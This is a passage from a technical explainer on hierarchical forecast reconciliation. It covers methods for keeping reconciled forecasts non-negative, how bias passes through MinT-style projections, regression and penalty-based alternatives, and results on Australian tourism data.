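In larger problems, it is hard to know which series should be zero. Block principal pivoting, an exact method, starts by fixing a guessed set of series at zero and solving for the rest. It then checks for free series that came out negative and for fixed series whose multipliers show that raising them above zero would reduce the distance. It switches these series between fixed and free and repeats. In the example, it starts with no series fixed, gets B = −1, fixes B at zero and solves again. It then stops because raising B would increase the distance.

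Clipping is quicker. It replaces negative parts with zero and recomputes the total, which gives (107, 107, 0), with a squared distance of 9.375. The exact optimum splits the change between T and A, whereas clipping applies all of it to T. If the total is the more reliable forecast, a forecaster can keep it and subtract the excess from the positive parts. Girolimetto (2025), in *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation*, gives an example with a total of 40 and parts of 35, −5 and 10. Clipping raises the total to 45. Keeping the total at 40 and reducing the positive parts in proportion gives parts of 31.1, 0 and 8.9.

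A third approach alternates between clipping and reconciling. Clipping and then reconciling (106, 107, −1) gives (106.5, 106.75, −0.25), and the next round leaves B at −0.0625. The sequence converges to the exact optimum here because every round clips only B. If the set of clipped series changes between rounds, the limit may not be the optimum. Dykstra's algorithm corrects for this by storing the change each step makes and undoing it before the next step of the same kind.

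Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the problem with 106,408 forecasts. The unrestricted formula took 0.01 seconds, the alternating method 4.65 seconds, Dykstra's algorithm 5.30 seconds, and a general-purpose solver 218 seconds. On the full problem, the alternating method took 388 minutes and Dykstra's algorithm took 489. Both reduced the square root of the sum of squared negative values from about 5.4 million to 9,650, leaving a few small negative forecasts.

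Girolimetto tested the same alternating method on the tourism data, calling it the negative forecasts correction algorithm, and found it the slowest. It converged only after he loosened the tolerance to 10⁻³. The two papers used different data, weights and tolerances, so neither ranking of speeds is likely to hold everywhere. Every base forecast in his study was non-negative, but all the reconciliation methods produced some negative forecasts. Clipping took almost no extra time and was about as accurate as the exact optimum, sometimes more so. These results come from only one data set, though it has many zeros.

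Another shortcut fixes every negative series at zero and reconciles the others, repeating until no negatives remain. It matched the exact optimum throughout the tourism study, but Girolimetto constructs a case where it doesn't. There, two totals share a middle part, and unrestricted reconciliation makes both outer parts negative. The shortcut permanently sets both to zero, but one of them is 0.09 in the optimum.

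### Why the result can be biased

The unbiasedness proof relied on M being a fixed matrix. With the non-negativity condition, the adjustment depends on which series reach zero, and that depends on the base forecast. The map is therefore no longer linear, and no single M describes it.

Suppose the mean is (112, 110, 2), and the base forecast is equally likely to be (100, 110, 2) or (124, 110, 2). Unrestricted reconciliation gives (106, 107, −1) or (118, 113, 5), which average (112, 110, 2). Non-negative reconciliation changes only the first result, to (106.67, 106.67, 0), and the average becomes (112.33, 109.83, 2.5). The forecast for B is then 0.5 too high on average, because the non-negativity condition raises the negative forecast for B to zero and leaves the positive one unchanged.

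Choosing W to prevent negatives has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues prove that the unrestricted result is positive if all base forecasts are positive, each series appears in exactly one constraint, and the variances are proportional to the base forecasts. With these variances, the base forecasts (100, 110, 2) become (105.66, 103.77, 1.89). But W then depends on the base forecasts, so the map is again not linear. For example, if the parts always add up to 100 and the forecast of the total is equally likely to be 90 or 110, the reconciled total is 94.74 or 104.76, which averages 99.75 instead of 100.

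The exact non-negative optimum is biased, but by the weighted distance it is at least as close as the unrestricted forecast to every possible outcome. This is because the coherent vectors with no negative entries form a convex set, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If sales turn out to be (112, 110, 2), for example, the squared distance falls from 9 to 7.33. Clipping can increase the distance, because it can move the total away from the outcome. If sales are (100, 100, 0), the squared distance is 17 for the unrestricted forecast, 16.67 for the optimum and 18.375 after clipping.

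## What to do when the base forecasts are biased

Reconciliation keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased, but it doesn't fully correct biased ones. It removes part of a bias, spreads part of it to other series, and leaves some biases unchanged.

### How a bias passes through the projection

Write d for the bias, the average amount by which the base forecasts exceed the outcomes, so that E(ŷ) = μ + d. The mean μ is coherent, so Mμ = μ and

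E(Mŷ) = Mμ + Md = μ + Md

Reconciliation therefore changes the bias from d to Md. Suppose the forecast of T is 6 too high on average, the forecasts of A and B are unbiased, and the variances are 8, 4 and 4. The average incoherence is then 6. The projection subtracts half of it from T and adds a quarter to each of A and B, so the bias changes from (6, 0, 0) to (3, 1.5, 1.5). T's bias halves, but the forecasts of A and B are now 1.5 too high on average.

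The mean squared error of a forecast is its error variance plus the square of its bias. For A, reconciliation lowers the variance from 4 to 3 but introduces a bias of 1.5, which adds 1.5² = 2.25, so the mean squared error rises from 4 to 5.25. For T, the mean squared error falls from 44 to 13, and the sum over the three series falls from 52 to 23.5.

Every projection onto the coherent subspace leaves a bias of (2, 1, 1) unchanged because the bias is coherent. It adds 2 to both the forecast of T and the sum of the forecasts of its parts, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

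The projection M removes part of a bias d and leaves the coherent part, Md. The split depends on W. For one choice of W, a bias of (6, 0, 0) is reduced to (3, 1.5, 1.5), and the projection removes (3, −1.5, −1.5). OLS leaves (4, 2, 2). Bottom-up leaves no bias, because only the forecast of T is biased and bottom-up ignores it.

Forecasting in logarithms is a common source of bias. If a model predicts the logarithm of sales with normal errors, converting the prediction back gives the median of sales, which is below the mean. Suppose the means are (100, 60, 40) and the errors in logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.2 for T and 0.3 for each part. The forecasts are then too low by about 2.0, 2.6 and 1.8. Reconciliation changes these shortfalls to 3.2, 2.0 and 1.2, which makes the forecast of the total worse. Multiplying each forecast by exp(σ²/2) before reconciling, where σ is the standard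 deviation of its error in logarithms, corrects the bias.

### Finding each kind of bias in past errors

Incoherent bias makes the average incoherence differ from zero. Suppose that in the firm's eight months of records every forecast of T had been 6 higher. The incoherences would be 6, −2, 10, 10, 10, 6, 6 and 2, with a mean of 6. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of months, here 4.28/√8 = 1.5. The mean is four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of bias. This test needs only the past forecasts, so the firm can run it before any outcomes arrive. It can't show which series is biased, because T being 6 too high and A being 6 too low produce the same incoherence. Identifying the biased series requires the average error of each one.

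To find the coherent kind, the forecaster needs the outcomes. If all the forecasts had been too high by (2, 1, 1), the average incoherence would still be zero, and the average error of T would be −2 with a standard error of 1.07. That is 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. Reconciling the past forecasts first gives a sharper test, because it reduces the noise and leaves the coherent bias alone. The standard error for T drops to 0.76, and the same average error is now 2.6 standard errors from zero. (Estimating M from the same eight months makes this look slightly more certain than it is.)

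Both tests look more certain than they are when the errors come from forecasts made several months ahead, because those errors overlap. In a hierarchy of 112 series, a threshold of two standard errors will also flag five or six by chance.

A third kind of bias varies with the situation but averages zero. In the one-factor process, where a hidden factor drives both parts, the forecasts of A and B were too low after a rise and too high after a fall. Neither test detects this bias, but regressing past errors on past forecasts does, because the slopes would be zero if the forecasts contained no usable information about their own errors.

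### Correcting the bias, then projecting

The simplest remedy for a constant bias is to subtract an estimate of it:

ỹ = M(ŷ − d̂)

Here d̂ is the average past forecast minus the average outcome. If d̂ is (6, 0, 0), subtracting it from the base forecast (110, 60, 40) gives (104, 60, 40), which reconciliation changes to (102, 61, 41). If d̂ is (2, 1, 1), the reconciled forecast is (103, 61.5, 41.5).

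For a given M, subtracting d̂ before reconciling gives the same answer as subtracting Md̂ afterwards, because M is linear. But the order can affect M through the estimate of W. The formula Ŵ = (1/N) Σ eₜeₜ′ doesn't subtract the mean error, so a bias of 6 raises T's diagonal entry from 8 to 8 + 36 = 44. After correcting the bias, the forecaster should use 8. Correcting first is equivalent to adding an intercept to the regression of past errors on past incoherence.

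If the forecaster doesn't correct the bias, leaving the mean error in the covariance estimate partly compensates for it. In the example, the projection then removes 85% of the incoherence by adjusting T's forecast, which leaves a bias of only (0.92, 0.46, 0.46). This has no effect on a coherent bias, because dd′C′ = 0 when Cd = 0 and the bias drops out of the formula.

The table gives the summed mean squared error of several methods. The method in the last row estimates the bias from eight past months with independent errors, and all the methods treat the error variances as known.

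| Method | Bias (6, 0, 0) | Bias (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 52 | 22 |
| OLS | 34.67 | 16.67 |
| Projection, variances 8, 4, 4 | 23.5 | 16 |
| Bottom-up | 16 | 22 |
| Projection, mean error left in W | 14.15 | 16 |
| Correct the bias, then project | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Correction removes the bias but adds variance. Estimating d̂ from N independent months raises the variance by a fraction 1/N, which takes the sum from 10 to 11.25 here. If there was no bias, the correction only adds 1.25 to the total mean squared error. Correction reduces that error only if the squared bias remaining after reconciliation, summed over the series, exceeds 10/N.

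Panagiotelis and three co-authors tested this remedy on Australian tourism data in 2021 and found that correcting the bias and then reconciling worked better than doing either alone. Wickramasuriya, summarising their results, adds that reconciliation reduced the damage when the correction failed. That fits the algebra, because a wrong correction is another bias and the projection removes its incoherent part. Panagiotelis and co-authors preferred correcting the bias first to abandoning projections, which would lose the guarantee that reconciliation never moves a forecast further from the outcome in weighted distance.

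### Dropping the condition MS = S

A constant correction can't fix forecasts that overreact. Suppose average sales are (100, 60, 40), and sales move only half as far from that average as the forecasts predict. When the base forecast is (120, 70, 50), the best guess is (110, 65, 45). The base forecast is already coherent, so a projection leaves it unchanged, and any method that improves it must violate MS = S.

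Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, start from the full mean squared error. For a method ỹ = SGŷ it is the sum of two terms:

- squared bias: the sum of squares of SGd + (SGS − S)β, where β holds the means of the free series
- variance: the sum of the error variances

SGd is the part of the base forecasts' bias d that remains after reconciliation. Reconciliation adds the bias (SGS − S)β when it changes vectors that are already coherent. MinT assumes that d is zero and requires SGS = S, so only the variance remains. Ben Taieb and Koo drop both conditions and accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

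Their method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the G with the smallest average squared error on past dates that the base models didn't see. The solution is

G = B′Ŷ(Ŷ′Ŷ)⁻¹

Each row of Ŷ holds the base forecasts for one past date, and the matching row of B holds the outcomes of the free series. This is an ordinary regression of each free series on all n base forecasts.

The regression fails if Ŷ′Ŷ has no inverse, which happens when there are more series than past dates or when the base forecasts are always coherent. Good models make nearly coherent forecasts, so the regression becomes less stable as its inputs improve. Ben Taieb and Koo therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of G and those of the bottom-up matrix. As λ increases from zero, the result moves from the plain regression to bottom-up forecasts. They also tried a penalty that pulls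 G towards zero, but it pulls the forecasts towards zero too, which makes little sense for quantities that are always positive.

Wickramasuriya's unconstrained MinT is the same regression with true averages in place of past ones:

G = E(bŷ′)[E(ŷŷ′)]⁻¹

Here b is the vector of outcomes of the free series. She proved that regressing b on all the base forecasts gives every series a mean squared error no larger than under MinT. MinT computes its corrections from the incoherences, which are weighted sums of the base forecasts, so the regression includes MinT's correction as one option.

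That holds if the averages are known and stable over time. If they are estimated from a short record, the advantage can vanish. The regression has n coefficients for each series, while MinT has p. In Wickramasuriya's tourism data, the unconstrained method cut the squared error by 6.4%, more than any other method, when she split the national total by four purposes of travel. When she split it by states and territories, the method raised the error by 5.9%. On the training data it had cut the error most both times, by 6.6% and 8.9%.

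*Information combination*, the 2026 method of Nguyen and colleagues, uses the same regression and adds a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients:

ỹ = B̂′ŷ, with B̂ = (X′X + νD)⁻¹X′Y

The rows of X are past base forecasts, the rows of Y are the outcomes of all the series, and D is the diagonal of X′X. The forecasts are coherent for any ν, because CB̂′ has CY′ as a factor, and CY′ is zero. This requires every series to have the same regressors and the same ν.

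The penalty, whose strength is ν, adds bias to reduce variance. With ν = 0 the coefficients are unbiased but very noisy. A large ν reduces the noise but pulls the forecasts towards a fixed point. Nguyen and colleagues recommend subtracting the historical means first, so that this point is the historical mean rather than zero. For trending series, they suggest pulling the forecasts towards the last value plus average growth. An alternative penalty, the multivariate lasso, drops some base forecasts from all the equations at once.

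These methods rely on the past relationship between forecasts and outcomes continuing to hold. Suppose the firm opens new shops and mean sales double to (200, 120, 80). A good base forecast of (200, 120, 80) is coherent, so a projection leaves it unchanged. A regression that has learned to halve every departure from the old means, (100, 60, 40), returns (150, 90, 60).

### Leaving out poor series

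A single bad forecast can make the reconciled forecasts for other series worse, as T's bias of 6 did. Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2025), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, set the weights on such a forecast to zero and reweight the rest. The series still gets a reconciled forecast, calculated from the remaining base forecasts.

Each column of G holds the weights on one base forecast. One version of the method, a group lasso, chooses G to minimise

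½(ŷ − SGŷ)′W⁻¹(ŷ − SGŷ) + λ Σ wⱼ‖gⱼ‖ subject to GS = I

where gⱼ is column j, ‖gⱼ‖ is its length, and wⱼ sets how heavily to penalise it. A larger λ sets more columns to zero. Another version charges a fixed price for each series it keeps. Both preserve unbiasedness, and this limits how much they can discard. At least n − p forecasts must stay, and those that stay must determine all the others. With three series the forecaster can drop one at most. A further version omits GS = I and fits G to past data, like empirical risk minimisation with whole columns removed.

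Dropping a biased forecast removes its bias but also loses its information. In the running example, dropping T's forecast gives bottom-up reconciliation, with a summed mean squared error of 16. Keeping it gives 10 + 0.375b², where b is its bias, so dropping it is better only if |b| exceeds 4.

Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2024) simulated seven series 500 times and spoiled the model for one bottom series, AA. The fixed-penalty version of selection with variance weights kept AA in only 19% of runs. It always kept AB, the other part of the same group, from which AA can be recovered by subtraction. With these weights, selection increased the reduction in average one-step-ahead root mean squared error from 12.4% to 17.3%. MinT reduced this error by 17.5% without selection and 17.6% with it, evidently because its covariance matrix already gave AA little weight. Selection is therefore mainly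 useful when the forecaster has to use a crude W. Bottom-up has to use the AA forecast, and it raised the error of the total by 57.8%.

### What combining information adds in a simulation

Nguyen and colleagues used the one-factor process to separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of pooling information. They gave each forecaster the best possible forecast from that series' own past and gave each method its true weights, so that estimation error played no role. Over 10,000 forecasts, the summed mean squared errors were:

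| Method | Own past only | B's forecaster knows the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

The gains in the first column are all small. MinT removes 0.4% of the error and information combination removes 1.3%. In this symmetric process, the best forecast of each part is half the best forecast of T, which gives error variances of 4.99 for T and about 1.75 for each part, or 8.49 in total. Information combination reproduces this top-down rule with equal shares, so it does as well as a forecast made from the whole history, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it falls short of one. MinT can't use the rule, because the rule changes coherent forecasts.

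In the second column, the forecaster of B knows next month's factor, while the others still know only the past values of their own series. This is closer to a practical problem, and Nguyen and colleagues compare it to a finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments when it forecasts government spending. No forecast can bring the sum below 4, the variance of the pure noise. Information combination reaches 4, apart from simulation error, by ignoring the other two forecasts and deriving all its forecasts from B's.

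MinT comes close to the best result without using B's forecast directly. When the factor jumps, only B's forecast moves, so the jump appears in the incoherence, and MinT's weights take advantage of this. If the forecasts of T and A always agreed with each other, the incoherence would reveal the jump exactly. They disagree slightly, so MinT reaches 4.343 rather than 4. OLS has fixed weights and uses almost none of the information about the factor in B's forecast.

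### Results on Australian tourism

With real data, the weights have to come from past errors. Nguyen and colleagues forecast 112 monthly series of nights spent away from home, covering the country, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. They used windows of 120 months and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They produced the base forecasts with two families of automatic models, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. ARIMA predicts from a series' own past values and errors, while exponential smoothing tracks a level, trend and season.

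The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, averaged over the 12 horizons. The last column uses exponential smoothing and the others use ARIMA.

| Method | Country | States | Zones | Regions | All | All, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1% | +22.5% | +4.0% | 0 | +34.2% | +20.6% |
| OLS | +0.7% | −4.5% | −6.8% | −4.8% | −2.4% | −1.1% |
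| Variance weights | +28.2% | +5.9% | −4.2% | −4.0% | +13.7% | +8.3% |
| Shrunk MinT | +16.1% | +0.4% | −7.2% | −5.7% | +6.0% | +4.8% |
| Unconstrained, no penalty | +300% | +360% | +380% | +411% | +341% | +2,778% |
| Information combination, lasso | −4.4% | −10.2% | −12.3% | −11.1% | −7.8% | −5.4% |
| Information combination, ridge | −6.3% | −11.5% | −15.1% | −14.1% | −9.9% | −7.0% |

Shrunk MinT helped the zones and regions but raised the national error by 16%, or by 10% with exponential smoothing. Adding up the regional forecasts gives a very poor national forecast here, probably because they miss the same national movements, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Methods that give the regional forecasts more weight because their individual errors are small carry some of this combined error into the national forecast.

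The unconstrained regression without a penalty had more than four times the base error for ARIMA and about 29 times for exponential smoothing. It fits 112 coefficients per series to 120 months, using regressors that nearly satisfy the aggregation constraints. Wickramasuriya's theorem applies to this method, and so does her warning about short records. Ridge uses the same regressors and did best, so the penalty explains the improvement.

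Ridge also did better than the lasso with ARIMA forecasts. Visitors often tour several places in one region, so neighbouring forecasts are similar. The lasso discards some that are still slightly informative. With exponential smoothing, neither penalty was better at every level.

The ranking deserves some caution because Nguyen and colleagues tried several variants of their method, and the table shows the strongest one for ARIMA, which does not rescale the data. The weakest variant with an intercept, a lasso on rescaled data, cut the average ARIMA error by only 1.1%, less than OLS did. With exponential smoothing, though, every variant beat OLS on average. The base model also mattered, since switching from ARIMA to exponential smoothing cut the average base error by 5.5%, over half of the reduction that the best reconciliation added.

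### Choosing a remedy

Start with the cause. A missing correction for logarithms, or a manager who always rounds up, is best fixed in the base forecast.

Without a record of past errors, a forecaster cannot estimate bias and is left with OLS or structural weights. With a short record, say two or three years of monthly data, a reasonable approach is to test the average incoherence and the average reconciled errors, subtract any bias more than about two standard errors from zero, and then project. Such a record is only long enough to estimate about one number per series.

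With a longer record and series that fluctuate around stable levels, ridge information combination is worth trying, especially if some forecasters know things that others don't. The regression needs a penalty unless there are many times more past dates than series. If levels or trends are shifting, a projection is the better choice because it won't pull a correct forecast back towards an old average.

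It makes sense to drop a series if its forecasts are clearly bad and W is crude. If there are enough data to estimate W well, using that estimate will usually make dropping the series unnecessary.

### Comparing methods on new data

These rules only narrow the options, and the final choice has to come from comparing those that remain on the firm's own data. The in-sample results above show why the comparison must use months left out of every step of the calculation.

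1. Choose a first window, such as 120 months. Fit the base models on it and forecast the next 12 months.
2. Using that window only, estimate W, the bias and any penalty. For the penalty, hold back the last part of the window (Nguyen and colleagues used 40 months), try a range of values, and keep the one with the smallest error there.
3. Reconcile with every candidate method, including the base forecasts, OLS and corrected-then-projected MinT, and store the errors.
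4. Move the window forward by one month and repeat. The tourism data gave 144 starting points.

If the best penalty lies at the edge of the range, a wider range may contain a better one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the default range in the R package glmnet stopped too early for their data, so they wrote their own rule for setting it.

It is better to compare the methods level by level. The national series is one of 112 in the tourism data, but it accounts for about 48% of the average squared error, so an overall average mostly reflects how well a method forecasts the total. Dividing each series' error by that of its base forecast before averaging gives small series more weight.

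To judge whether a difference between two methods is real, one can compare the mean of the monthly differences in their squared errors with its standard error, allowing for overlap between forecasts at longer horizons. The last two or three years of data should be left out of the comparison. The best of ten methods has usually been a little lucky, so its error on those final years is a fairer estimate of its future error.
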